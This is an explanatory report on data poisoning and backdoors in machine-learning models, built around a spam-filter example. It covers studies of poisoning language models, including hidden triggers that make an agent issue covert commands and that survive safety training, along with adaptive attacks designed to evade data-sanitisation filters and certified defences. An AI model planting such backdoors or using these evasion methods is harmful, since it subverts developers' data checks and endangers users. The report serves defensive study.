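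*SilentCall* (2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but its threshold was very different from the one Souly and colleagues found. It reports 161 training runs intended to make a model with 4 billion parameters issue hidden commands to outside software. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up almost half the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. The amount of harmless data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of whether harmless data dilutes the effect of poisoned examples than Souly and colleagues' experiment.

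An attacker who wants a complicated trigger, perhaps to make accidental discovery less likely, may also need much more poisoned data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers made of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. With nine strings, some runs failed to reach the target error even with 10,000 examples, and with ten strings most runs failed.

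Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that developers use to make a model helpful and safe, but they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of them. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) measured whether backdoors survived this later training, after 0.1% of the initial training data had been poisoned, a far larger share than 250 documents. In one test, a 4-billion-parameter model responded to the trigger as the attacker wanted in 12.5% of attempts after the last stage, compared with 1.3% for a 600-million-parameter model. The backdoor was much less reliable than those in the image experiments, but later training had not removed it. It is unclear whether these results apply to larger models, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the 250-document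 result does not prove that so few documents could create a complex behaviour in a frontier model.

The company can't work out from these numbers how many emails a spammer would need. To estimate this, it could attack a copy of its own filter. It would add a footer to 10, 100 and 1,000 spam messages in separate copies of the training set, mark those messages as legitimate, retrain the filter on each copy, and count how much other spam with the footer gets through. The results would apply only to that trigger and training procedure, and a better attack might need fewer messages.

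## Controlling and checking the training data

An attacker must get poisoned messages into the training set, even if the attack needs only a few, and the company can make that harder. It can restrict who adds or changes data, record where each message came from, verify that nothing has changed since, check a sample of the labels, filter out suspicious messages, and test the trained classifier on mail from a separate source. It has to repeat all of this whenever it retrains.

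Governments now recommend most of these steps. *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In its 22 May alert, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA urged federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

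### Who wrote what

Staff supply the labels in the company's training set, and anyone with an email address can supply text. The company can control its staff fairly tightly. Each person who sorts mail should have a separate account, only a few people should be able to release a data set for training, and nobody should be able to overwrite an old label without a record of the change. The company can't control what strangers send, so these limits protect much more against label flipping than against clean-label poisoning.

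A provenance record for one message might contain when it arrived, which server it came from, which account labelled it and when. The joint guidance recommends keeping such records in an append-only ledger, where a correction is a new entry and the old one stays. It also recommends that whoever changes the data sign the change digitally, with a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.

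Suppose the company learns in June that an attacker took over three staff accounts in March. With provenance records, it can find all the labels from those accounts, remove them and retrain. Without the records, it would have to recheck all 100,000 labels, which would take about 278 hours at ten seconds each. But the records don't reveal the takeover itself, because labels from a hijacked account have valid signatures like any others.

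### What a matching hash proves

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short code called a hash, which is 256 bits long for SHA-256. Changing a single character in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The company can compute the hash of its training set when it approves the data and again just before training. If the hashes match, the data is the same. This works only if an attacker who can edit the data cannot also edit the stored hash, so the company should store the hash separately or sign it.

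Hashes matter most when many parties handle the data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied large image collections that their maintainers publish only as lists of web addresses with captions. Users must download the images from the original sites, sometimes years later. By then some of the sites' domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can serve different images at the old addresses. For \$60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images.

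Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests for images without serving any. They found that an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads of the data sets. In a simulation, they trained a model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 of its images, or 0.00025%. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of cases. They looked for signs that anyone had already done this to real data and found none.

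If the maintainer publishes a hash of each image along with its address, the downloader can discard every image that no longer matches. This stops the attack, but it also discards images that website owners have only resized or recompressed. One collection from 2018 had 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Looser "perceptual" hashes ignore small changes, but an attacker can design an image to fool them.

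Some maintainers have acted on the warning. By the time the paper was revised in 2024, six of the data sets came with SHA-256 hashes, and the most popular download tool had an option to check them. But three large collections released after the paper's first version had no hashes. Hashes also help only if someone checks them. Two older collections of faces had long included hashes, but Carlini and colleagues examined six popular download scripts for each and found only one per collection that could verify them. Under the 2025 guidance, maintainers should attach hashes and users should check them at download.

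The same paper gives an example of poisoned data with a valid hash. Many text data sets come from Wikipedia's snapshots, which are copies of the whole encyclopedia made at regular intervals. Editors usually revert vandalism quickly, but an attacker who can predict when the snapshot process will reach an article can change it just beforehand. Carlini and colleagues estimated that such an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles, not counting limits such as account blocks. The snapshot's hash would still match, because every user would have received the vandalised text as it was published. The remedy is to delay the snapshot's release by perhaps a day so that it can include trusted moderators' corrections.

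If an attacker flips 500 labels in the training data for the company's filter before the hash is computed, checking the hash won't detect the change, so somebody has to examine the data itself.

### How many planted labels an audit misses

The most direct check is for a trusted person to relabel a random sample of messages, without seeing the existing labels, and compare the results. If a fraction $q$ of the labels is false and the auditor checks $n$ of them, the probability of finding no false label is approximately

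$$(1-q)^n.$$

With 500 planted labels among 100,000, $q$ is 0.005. An audit of 1,000 messages will find five of them on average and has less than a 1% chance of finding none. The company would therefore probably learn that something was wrong, but about 495 planted labels would remain in the data.

| Messages checked | Chance of finding none of 500 planted labels | None of 50 | None of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
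| 100 | 61% | 95% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 60% | 97% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.5% | 73% |

The last column covers an attack like the one on a nearest-neighbour classifier, where three flipped labels were enough to let a chosen message through. Even an audit of a tenth of the data would probably miss all three.

When the audit finds no false labels, the same formula still gives an upper limit on their number, and a certificate against poisoning needs a limit of this kind. If 1,000 random checks find none, the company can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of the labels are false, or 300 in the whole set.

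Accidental errors make the audit harder to interpret. If staff mislabel 1% of messages by mistake, an audit of 1,000 should find about ten errors without an attack and about 15 with the 500 planted labels. Even without an attack, an audit would find 15 or more errors about one time in twelve, so the total alone can't establish whether someone tampered with the data. The auditor should also look at which messages were mislabelled and who labelled them.

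Sampling labels from each account helps auditors find hijacked accounts. Suppose 200 employees each labelled 500 messages, and 500 false labels all came from three hijacked accounts. About a third of each hijacked account's labels would then be false. An auditor who checks 20 labels per account, 4,000 in all, will typically find six or seven errors in each hijacked account and none in most of the others. An attacker who controls many accounts can avoid this by planting two or three false labels through each one. None of these audits would detect clean-label poisoning.

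### Choosing what to inspect

Software can pick out the messages whose labels look wrong, instead of picking messages at random. One widely used method is confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang published in 2021. The company divides its data into, say, five parts, trains a filter on four and uses it to estimate the probability that each message in the fifth is spam. It repeats this until every message has an estimate from a filter that did not train on it. The software then averages the estimates for messages labelled "spam". If the average is 0.93, any message labelled "legitimate" with a spam probability of at least 0.93 is suspect. The software applies the same rule in reverse, with a separate threshold, to find suspect messages labelled "spam".

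This works well for isolated mistakes. In the earlier example of 500 spam messages whose words occur in no other mail, the filter's estimate settles near the share of copies labelled "spam". If an attacker relabels 25 of them, the estimate is about 0.95, so the filter's decision doesn't change, and the software flags all 25. If the attacker relabels 300, the estimate falls to 0.4, which does change the decision, and the software flags none of them. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang assumed that the chance of a labelling error depends only on the message's true class, which isn't the case when an attacker concentrates on one campaign.

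Another approach, called RONI ("reject on negative impact"), measures how each example affects accuracy. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed it in 2008, along with a second defence and the attacks on SpamBayes. The company trains one filter on a small trusted set and another on the same set plus one new message, then compares their errors on validation messages. If the new message makes the filter noticeably worse, the company rejects the message.

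RONI suits the dictionary attack because each attack message does visible damage by itself. It is much weaker when the damage is narrow, because the validation set contains neither the customer's order targeted by the focused attack nor the backdoor footer. Poisoned messages may also do harm only in combination, so that adding or removing any one of them changes almost nothing.

### Removing outliers, and attacks designed to survive it

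Other filters remove messages that are unlike the rest, without regard to accuracy. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five. The simplest removes the messages farthest from the average of their class. A variant measures distance only along the line between the two class averages, since that direction is the most relevant to telling the classes apart. The third trains a classifier on all the data and removes the messages it fits worst. The fourth finds a few combinations of features that account for most of the variation in the data, and removes the messages they describe badly. The last removes messages far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

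All five filters rely on the plausible idea that a poisoned message closely resembling honest mail should have little effect, so an effective one ought to stand out. Koh and colleagues found that these filters stopped the existing attacks they tried. They then designed new attacks for an attacker who knows the training data, the test data and the defence.

The nearest-neighbour filter is easy to deceive. If an attacker inserts six identical messages, each has five neighbours at distance zero and passes, however strange the message is. Removing duplicates would stop this attack, but the attacker could use near-copies instead, and removing those would also remove messages from ordinary spam campaigns. Koh and colleagues proved that, for some linear classifiers with two classes, an attacker can concentrate the poison in just two distinct messages, repeated many times, without weakening the attack.

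For the other filters, the attacker searches for the most damaging messages that the removal rule would not remove. This search takes a lot of computation because testing each candidate means retraining the classifier. One of the new attacks avoids much of this computation by first choosing a "decoy", a classifier that does badly on honest test messages but has a low error on its training data. It then computes poisoned messages that lead training to the decoy. The decoy fits these messages well, so a filter that removes badly fitted examples keeps them.

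Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error of a linear spam classifier on the Enron email collection from 3% to 24%, despite the data filters in place. On film reviews, the error rose from 12% to 29%. These attackers knew more than most real ones would, but the results show that a filter's success against older attacks is weak evidence that it will stop an adaptive one.

People may still notice what the software misses. Koh and colleagues point out that a message can satisfy all the statistical rules and still look odd to an expert. If 3% of the data is poisoned, someone who reads 100 random messages should find about three of the attacker's. Automatic removal also discards genuine messages. If the company removes the most unusual 5% of its 100,000 messages and only 500 messages are poisoned, at least 4,500 of the 5,000 it removes are genuine. These are likely to include rare kinds of mail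 that the filter has few other chances to learn.

### Searching inside the network

Apart from its trigger, a backdoored image may look ordinary, so researchers have also searched for outliers among a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to answer. Spectral signatures takes all the training examples with the same label, finds the direction in which their activations vary most, and removes the examples farthest along it. This should catch poisoned examples because they share a strong signal produced by the trigger. Activation clustering instead sorts each class's activations into two groups. If the network recognises most dogs by their shape and a few by a red square, those few should form a small, separate group.

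Both methods work only if the poisoned examples are separate from the clean ones in the chosen representation. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) notes that stronger attacks break such defences by placing poisoned points close together or optimising them to avoid detection.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make the more general objection that a filter may be unable to remove only malicious patterns, because the data may not show which patterns are malicious. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large image collection, and kept the correct label "cat". A classifier trained on these pictures tended to call other things cats when a hat was added, but a photographer who likes to put hats on cats could have produced much the same data honestly. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ImageNet classifier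 answer "tennis ball", even though nobody had planted that trigger. A filter that removes every pattern that can take over a decision will therefore remove some that belong in the data.

Under this argument, filters can still find backdoors, but every filter depends on an assumption about the honest data or the attack and fails when that assumption is false. Spectral signatures work only if poisoned and honest examples produce separate activations. Other methods require a small trigger, and a hat is not small. Information from outside the data can also help. For example, a provenance record could show that all the pictures of cats with hats came from one new account rather than from a photographer's long-standing collection.

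### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues suggest an assumption connected to the attacker's own aim. They define a feature as anything an input either has or lacks, such as a hat, a footer or a pair of ears. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average margin by which classifiers favour the given label on examples with feature $\phi$, when exactly $k$ training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more such example:

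$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

When a model is trained without poisoned examples, the trigger does not produce the attacker's label, so the margin is low. If the attack works, the margin must be high when the model is trained on all the poisoned examples. Adding examples must therefore have a large effect somewhere in between. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature among those that occur in the same number of examples. They argue that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger, and that a defence would then have no reason to single out the planted one.

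To find the strongest feature without knowing what it looks like, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 classifiers on random subsets of the data, usually half of it. From these they estimated how much including each training example raises or lowers the margin on every other one. Poisoned examples strongly support one another because each teaches the classifier the same trigger. The filter searches for the group with the strongest mutual support and removes the examples that appear most often in the results. They proved that the best-scoring group is exactly the set of poisoned examples if the trigger is sufficiently stronger than any other feature and the estimates are accurate enough. Finding that group exactly takes too long in practice, so they used an approximate search.

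The method was tested on eight backdoor attacks against a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. For three of these attacks, the table shows how many test images containing the trigger the classifier still labelled correctly after filtering and retraining. The table includes a filter by Jin and colleagues that assumes poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones.

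| Attack and share of training images poisoned | No filter | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Jin and colleagues' filter | Strongest-feature filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Clean labels, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Clean labels, simpler attack, 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The new filter was the most consistent, but Jin and colleagues' filter did slightly better in six of the eight tests. The new filter also lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, partly because it removed at least 10% of the training set each time. Few developers have the resources to train 100,000 classifiers for one check, although these were small.

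In one test the assumption failed. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the images, so many that a model trained on a random half of the data learned the trigger fully, and adding one more poisoned image made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was therefore close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of half solved the problem, but Khaddaj and colleagues could see that something was wrong because they knew which images they had poisoned, which a company would not know. The attacks were also standard ones, not designed to defeat the new filter. An attacker willing to accept a trigger that works only sometimes could try to keep it weaker than a natural feature. The filter might then remove clean examples and leave the backdoor.

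### When the labels come from other software

A more recent test shows that manipulated data may contain few signs that a filter could detect. People who train malware detectors often get their labels from VirusTotal, which runs each file through more than 70 antivirus programs, and count a file as malicious if enough of the programs flag it. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) added a small, inactive fragment of known malware to harmless Android apps. On average, about 20 antivirus programs flagged the altered apps, though the apps were still harmless. The features that the detectors learn from didn't change, so each altered app entered the training data as an ordinary app labeled "malicious".

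In experiments with 40,000 apps, poisoning 1% of the training set reduced the detectors' performance by 15% when the researchers allowed few false alarms. In a targeted version, the attacker also adjusted the features and altered only 0.015% of the training data, which made the detectors flag a particular harmless app. Anomaly detectors did not catch the poisoned examples. Lan and colleagues also tried defences against clean-label poisoning, but these reduced performance by more than they thought acceptable in a working product.

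For data gathered from the web, the joint guidance suggests trusting an item only if many independent sources agree on it. Their agreement is good evidence only if the same trick doesn't fool all the sources. Here, 20 antivirus programs agreed because they all recognised the same fragment.

The guidance calls filtering web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor" and asks providers for evidence that their filters work. Its suggestion to outnumber poisoned examples by adding clean data is more doubtful, at least against backdoors. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor even in the models trained on the most clean text.

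### A test set from another source

After filtering, the company needs test messages that the attacker could not have reached. It could collect them from different mailboxes, have different people label them, and keep them where the staff who prepare the training data cannot change them. It should not use them for RONI or for choosing a filter's settings, because it would then be selecting the classifier that happens to do well on those messages.

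In the earlier example of 550 spam messages marked as legitimate, the tampered test set showed 100 errors instead of 150. On 10,000 separately collected messages with a similar mix, the classifier should make about 150 errors. The gap of half a percentage point is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but a real difference between the mailboxes might explain it. Reading the errors would help identify the cause, since about a third would come from the same campaign.

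A separate test set still won't contain a secret footer. The company can add attacks to the test set, but only ones that someone knows about or guesses.

### Retraining on what users send

All these checks apply to only one version of the data. A filter that retrains on new mail or users' reports gives attackers another chance each time, and the hash of last month's approved data cannot be used to check this month's additions.

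Gmail users can report messages as spam or not spam. Bursztein (2018), a Google researcher, writes in the overview *Attacks against machine learning* that spammers made at least four large attempts to mislead the filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. They flipped labels by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Bursztein recommends limiting how much any user or small group can contribute to the training data. Suppose an attacker submits 500 false labels from three hijacked accounts. If the company counts at most 20 reports from each account, only 60 of those labels count, and the attacker needs 25 accounts to add all 500. Criminals sell accounts, so the limit mostly makes the attack more expensive.

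In the VirusTotal incident, somebody uploaded many variants of one ransomware program, and the weakness was the automatic labelling. According to AVID (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, some variants could not run but still received the label of that ransomware family. All the variants had the same compilation timestamp. Checking where the new samples came from might have revealed this before anyone trained on them.

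The evidence is mixed on whether poisoning caused Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to begin posting racist messages on Twitter in 2016, although people often cite it as another example. Tay also generated text and was not a classifier. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reported that users had obtained some of the offensive posts by asking Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Other posts were Tay's own, and Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability it did not describe. The incident is better evidence that people will abuse a system that accepts their input than of how the abuse affected its training.

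The joint guidance calls for sanitizing data before every training run and verifying it again whenever user feedback enters a model. Checking new data separately is much more effective than checking it after it has been mixed with older data. Suppose a company receives 2,000 new messages in a week and 100 of them have planted labels. An audit of 200 messages from the new batch should find about ten. If the company first mixed the batch into its archive of 100,000 messages, an audit of 200 messages from the combined set would have about an 82% chance of finding none.

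Bursztein also advises comparing each new classifier with the previous one on the same live traffic, and releasing it only if it correctly handles a fixed set of known attacks and normal content. The comparison can reveal changes in behavior that don't affect accuracy. If two filters both have a 1% error rate but disagree on 300 of 50,000 messages, staff can read those 300 and see whether most come from one sender.

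A patient attacker can keep each week's change small, and the slowest poisoning of Huang and colleagues' detector of network attacks was the hardest to notice. It is therefore risky to rely on the guidance that slow changes in performance more likely come from natural shifts in the data and abrupt ones from an attack, though this may hold for hasty attackers. The company can compare each new filter with one from a year ago as well as last week's, but ordinary changes in mail will then cause many of the disagreements between the filters.

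## Proving that limited tampering with training data cannot change a decision

Some poisoned messages will get past any set of checks. A certificate against poisoning proves that the filter would give a particular message the same label even if up to a certain number of training examples had been different. The company therefore doesn't have to find the poisoned examples or guess the attacker's method.

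It is hard to prove that limited tampering cannot change a decision when a classifier is trained in the ordinary way, because one training example can affect every weight and therefore every decision. Most certified methods instead train many classifiers, each on a small part of the data, and let them vote.

### One vote for each part of the data

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into non-overlapping parts, train one classifier on each part and choose the class with the most votes. The assignment of an example to a part must depend only on the example itself, so they use a hash of the example. If the company assigned messages to parts in order of arrival, one extra message at the start would move every later message to a different part and could change all the classifiers. With a hash, inserting or removing one message changes only one part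 and therefore at most one vote. Training also has to be repeatable, so they sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed.

Suppose the company uses 50 classifiers to sort mail into several folders. For one message, 36 vote for "spam", 10 for "newsletters" and 4 for other folders. An attacker does best by turning votes for "spam" into votes for "newsletters", and each such vote narrows the gap by two. After 13 insertions or removals, the vote could be tied at 23 to 23. If the company's rule resolves this tie in favour of "spam", the decision stands and the certificate covers 13 changes. If the tie goes to "newsletters", it covers only 12. In general, the number of changes covered is

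$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $n_1$ is the number of votes for the winner, $n_2$ is the number for its rival, and $t$ is 1 if ties go to the rival and 0 if they don't. The brackets mean rounding down. With several rivals, the company takes the smallest result.

Replacing a message can count as two changes, because the hash may put the old and new messages in different parts. A certificate for 13 insertions or removals therefore covers only six replacements. Flipping a label can also count twice if the hash includes the label, since the relabelled message may move to another part. If the hash ignores labels, the message stays in the same part and the flip affects only one vote, so the same certificate covers 13 flipped labels. An attack that flips the labels of a target's three nearest neighbours would then change at most three of the 50 votes.

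The company has only the data it collected, which an attacker may already have altered, but the certificate can still cover the clean data. If every data set within 13 changes of the collected one gives the same decision, and the clean data set is within 13 changes, then the clean data would have given that decision too. The decision could still be wrong, because classifiers trained on clean data also make mistakes.

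A certified prediction can also be a mistake that an attacker caused. The earlier backdoor attack used 500 mislabelled spam messages containing the odd footer. Each of the 50 parts would get about ten of them, which may be enough for every classifier to learn the backdoor. If so, all 50 vote "legitimate" on new spam with the footer, and the formula gives 25, the highest value possible with 50 classifiers. The proof is still valid because it only covers up to 25 changes, and the attacker made 500.

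### Smaller parts make weaker classifiers

To cover more changes, the company has to split its data into more parts, so each classifier learns from fewer examples. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on MNIST, with 60,000 training images, and CIFAR-10, with 50,000. The last column of the table shows the number of changes at which certified accuracy is 50%, meaning that for half of the test images, the vote is correct and is certified to withstand that many changes.

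| Data and changes covered | Parts | Average accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, images inserted or removed | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, images inserted or removed | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, images inserted or removed | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, images inserted or removed | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
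| CIFAR-10, labels flipped | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, labels flipped | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

Digits are easy enough to learn that, with 3,000 parts, the vote is right 93% of the time even though each classifier sees only about 20 images and gets half of its answers wrong. The CIFAR-10 classifiers need more examples. Going from 50 parts to 250 made them so unreliable that the vote tolerated fewer changes, despite having five times as many classifiers. Even with 50 parts, the guarantee covers changes to only 0.018% of the training images, and accuracy is 70% on a task where ordinary training commonly exceeds 90%.

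In these figures, the attacker can choose a different set of changes for each test image. A single set of nine changes would probably mislead the classifier on far fewer images than the table implies.

The results for flipped labels are much better because they assume that nobody has altered the images. Software can then learn features from all 50,000 images without labels, and all the classifiers can share those features. Each classifier needs the labels in its own part of the data only for the last step of training. The company could use this version against an attacker who flips labels through hijacked staff accounts. It gives no guarantee against a spammer who writes some of the training messages, because their text would affect the shared features and therefore every vote.

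Each classifier trains quickly because it uses only a small part of the data. The 1,200 MNIST classifiers took about 20 seconds each on a single graphics processor, or 6.6 hours altogether, and separate machines could train them at the same time.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least $n$ clean examples to learn, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate at most a number of poisoned examples proportional to $N/n$. If 100 messages are enough to learn a spam filter, 100,000 messages can be split into 1,000 parts, and an attacker has to corrupt about half of the parts to change a decision. If the conjecture is true and each classifier learns from as few examples as possible, partitioning is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

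### Random bags instead of fixed parts

Bagging is an older way to combine classifiers. Each classifier trains on a "bag" of examples drawn at random from the full training set, so bags can share examples. Jinyuan Jia, Xiaoyu Cao and Neil Gong showed in 2020 that bagging also gives certificates.

Suppose an attacker has replaced 600 of 60,000 examples, or 1%, and each bag contains 50 draws, with every draw made from the full set. The share of bags that contain no replaced example is

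$$\left(1 - \frac{600}{60{,}000}\right)^{50} = 0.99^{50} \approx 60.5\%.$$

The attack does not affect the classifiers trained on these bags. In the worst case, the attacker controls the votes of all the other classifiers, 39.5% of the total. A class that would have had 95% of the votes on clean data therefore keeps at least 55.5%, and no rival can have more than 44.5%. By the same calculation, the decision would stay the same with up to 713 replacements.

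Bags have to be small for this to work. With 100 draws, only 36.6% of bags would contain none of the 600 replaced examples, and even a unanimous vote could not be certified. Against 1% poisoning, certificates are possible only for bags of at most 68 draws. The limit is this low partly because the calculation assumes that a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a classifier's vote, which is often too pessimistic.

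Random bags limit the attacker slightly more than fixed parts do. If the company split 60,000 examples into 1,200 parts of 50, an attacker who inserted 600 examples could put each in a different part and affect half the classifiers. The 600 replacements affect only 39.5% of random bags, because some bags contain several of them.

The 95% in this example is a share of all possible bags, and the company has to estimate it from a sample because nobody can train a classifier on every bag. If 950 of 1,000 classifiers vote for a class, the company can say with 99.9% confidence that the true share is at least about 93%. A bagging certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, unlike a partition certificate. Levine and Feizi's median certificates on both image sets were also larger than those Jia, Cao and Gong first reported.

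### Hiding a flipped label among random flips

In 2020, Elan Rosenfeld and three colleagues proposed a different defence against label flipping, which this report calls label smoothing. The company would keep all its examples but flip each label at random with a fixed probability $q$, then train a classifier. It would repeat this many times with new random flips and take a vote among the classifiers. An attacker's flip is then hard to distinguish from the random ones.

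Suppose the random noise flips each label with a probability of $q = 40\%$. A "spam" label then stays "spam" with a probability of 60%, but if the attacker flips it first, it ends up as "spam" with a probability of 40%. Flipping one label changes this probability by 20 percentage points, so it can't change any class's share of the vote by more than 20 points. Five flipped labels can change it by at most 36.5 points, because the noise also obscures how many labels the attacker flipped. A class with 95% of the votes would keep at least 58.5%.

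More noise gives more protection but makes learning harder. Learning with 40% noise takes 25 times as many examples as learning without noise, according to Angluin and Laird's formula.

Rosenfeld and colleagues used linear classifiers, for which they could calculate a limit on the result of the vote directly, without training thousands of classifiers. This makes the certificate exact, and computing it takes little time. It only works for linear classifiers, but these can use features that a neural network has learned from unlabelled data. Levine and Feizi compared this method, label smoothing, with their own partition method. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing tolerated 175 flipped labels for half of the test images, compared with 392 for the partition method. On MNIST, label smoothing classified fewer than 60% of test images correctly even without an attack.

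### Differential privacy as a defence

Some training methods limit the influence of each example for another reason, which is to prevent the finished model from revealing private information about anyone in the data. A randomised training method $M$ is differentially private with parameter $\epsilon$ if, for any two data sets $A$ and $B$ that differ in one example and any set $S$ of possible results,

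$$\Pr(M(A) \in S) \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr(M(B) \in S).$$

In 2019, Yuzhe Ma, Xiaojin Zhu and Justin Hsu used this property as a defence against poisoning. Changing one training example can multiply the probability that the filter misclassifies a given message by at most $e^{\epsilon}$, and changing $k$ examples can multiply it by at most $e^{k\epsilon}$. The same limit applies to the filter's expected error, which is the average of this probability over all messages.

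With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and five changed examples, the factor is $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, so an expected error of 5% can rise to at most about 8.2%. This expectation averages over the random choices made in training, so a particular filter may do worse.

The bound grows quickly with the number of changed examples. With 30, the factor is about 20, so the upper limit for an error that starts at 5% exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. To protect against 500 changed messages as well as it did against five, the company would need a parameter of 0.001.

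The usual way to make training private is to limit how far one example can move the weights at each step and then add random noise to every step. A smaller $\epsilon$ requires more noise, which usually lowers accuracy. Values of 1 or more are easier to train with, but at $\epsilon = 1$ five changed examples give a factor of 148. Many practical methods satisfy only a weaker definition, which adds a small probability $\delta$ to the right-hand side of the inequality and another term to the bound on the error.

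Unlike partitioning, this defence requires only one filter. It suits a company that already needs private training and expects very few poisoned examples.

### Bounding the loss of one trained classifier

Researchers have also tried to certify a single training run without the noise that privacy requires. In early work from 2017, Jacob Steinhardt, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang considered a company that removes outliers, such as messages too far from the average of their class, and then trains a linear classifier on the rest.

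Let $L(f)$ be the average loss of a filter $f$ on the clean training messages. The attacker adds poisoned messages equal to a fraction $\alpha$ of the clean ones. Each has to lie in the set $F$ of messages that the outlier rule accepts. Training chooses the filter $\hat f$ with the lowest total loss on clean and poisoned messages together, so its total loss is no higher than that of any other filter $f$. Losses are never negative, so its loss on the clean messages alone is no higher than that total either. It follows that

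$$L(\hat f) \le L(f) + \alpha \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell\big(f(x),y\big).$$

The company can use any filter $f$ on the right-hand side, so it looks for the one that gives the lowest limit. Suppose it finds a filter with an average loss of 0.05 on the clean messages and a loss of at most 4 on any message that the outlier rule accepts. If the attacker adds 3% more messages, the trained filter's average loss on the clean messages is at most $0.05 + 0.03 \times 4 = 0.17$. Under the loss function Steinhardt, Koh and Liang used, every misclassified message has a loss of at least 1, so the trained filter misclassifies at most 17% of the clean training messages.

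Without the outlier rule, the attacker could add a message with an enormous loss and the limit would be useless. The company also has to set the rule using trusted data. If it calculates the class averages from poisoned data, the attacker can shift them and change which messages the rule accepts.

This kind of limit applies to average error, so it gives no guarantee for any particular message. An attacker who wants to block one customer's order would succeed if that order fell within the 17%. Levine and Feizi also point out that extending the limit to future mail requires the clean training messages and the future messages to come from similar distributions.

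### Following every weight through training

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) certifies individual decisions of a single classifier by tracking all the weights that training could have produced. For each weight, the simplest version of the method calculates an interval containing every value the weight could have after any tampering the threat model allows.

The weight formula for a logistic regression filter shows how these intervals arise. Suppose each training update averages the contributions from a batch of 100 messages. One message contributes between −1 and 1 for a given word, so replacing it can change the average by at most 0.02. With a step size of 0.1, the word's weight can shift by at most 0.002 in either direction. At the next update, the honest messages' contributions become uncertain too, because they depend on the spam probabilities that the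 filter currently assigns. The intervals therefore keep widening, even when a batch contains none of the attacker's messages.

After training, the company adds up the intervals for the words in a message. If each weight is known to within 0.3 and a message has ten words, its score is known to within 3. A message with a score of 4 would then have a certificate, because no permitted tampering could bring its score below zero.

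The method works for classifiers trained by gradient descent, including neural networks, and doesn't require the company to train extra classifiers. It assumes the attacker may know everything about the training process. A preliminary version by the same group in 2024 included tests on data about energy use, medical images and driving. The intervals can become too wide to be useful because the method allows for every weight taking its worst value at once, which may be more than any single attack could achieve. A failure to certify a decision therefore doesn't mean that an attack exists.

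### Finding the worst attack exactly

A certification method is sound if every guarantee it gives is true, and complete if it finds every guarantee that holds. Abstract Gradient Training is sound but incomplete. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that is sound and complete.

One method writes the attack, every training step and the final test as one large optimisation problem. Each training example has a variable that is 1 if the attacker changed it and 0 if not, and these variables may add up to at most the number of changes allowed. Equations describe how each training update follows from the last. A general-purpose solver then searches for the changes that cause the most errors on a given test set. It tracks the most damaging attack found so far and an upper limit on the damage any attack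 could do. When the damage from that attack equals the upper limit, the attack is the worst possible and the limit is an exact certificate. If the solver runs out of time first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate, though it may overstate the possible damage.

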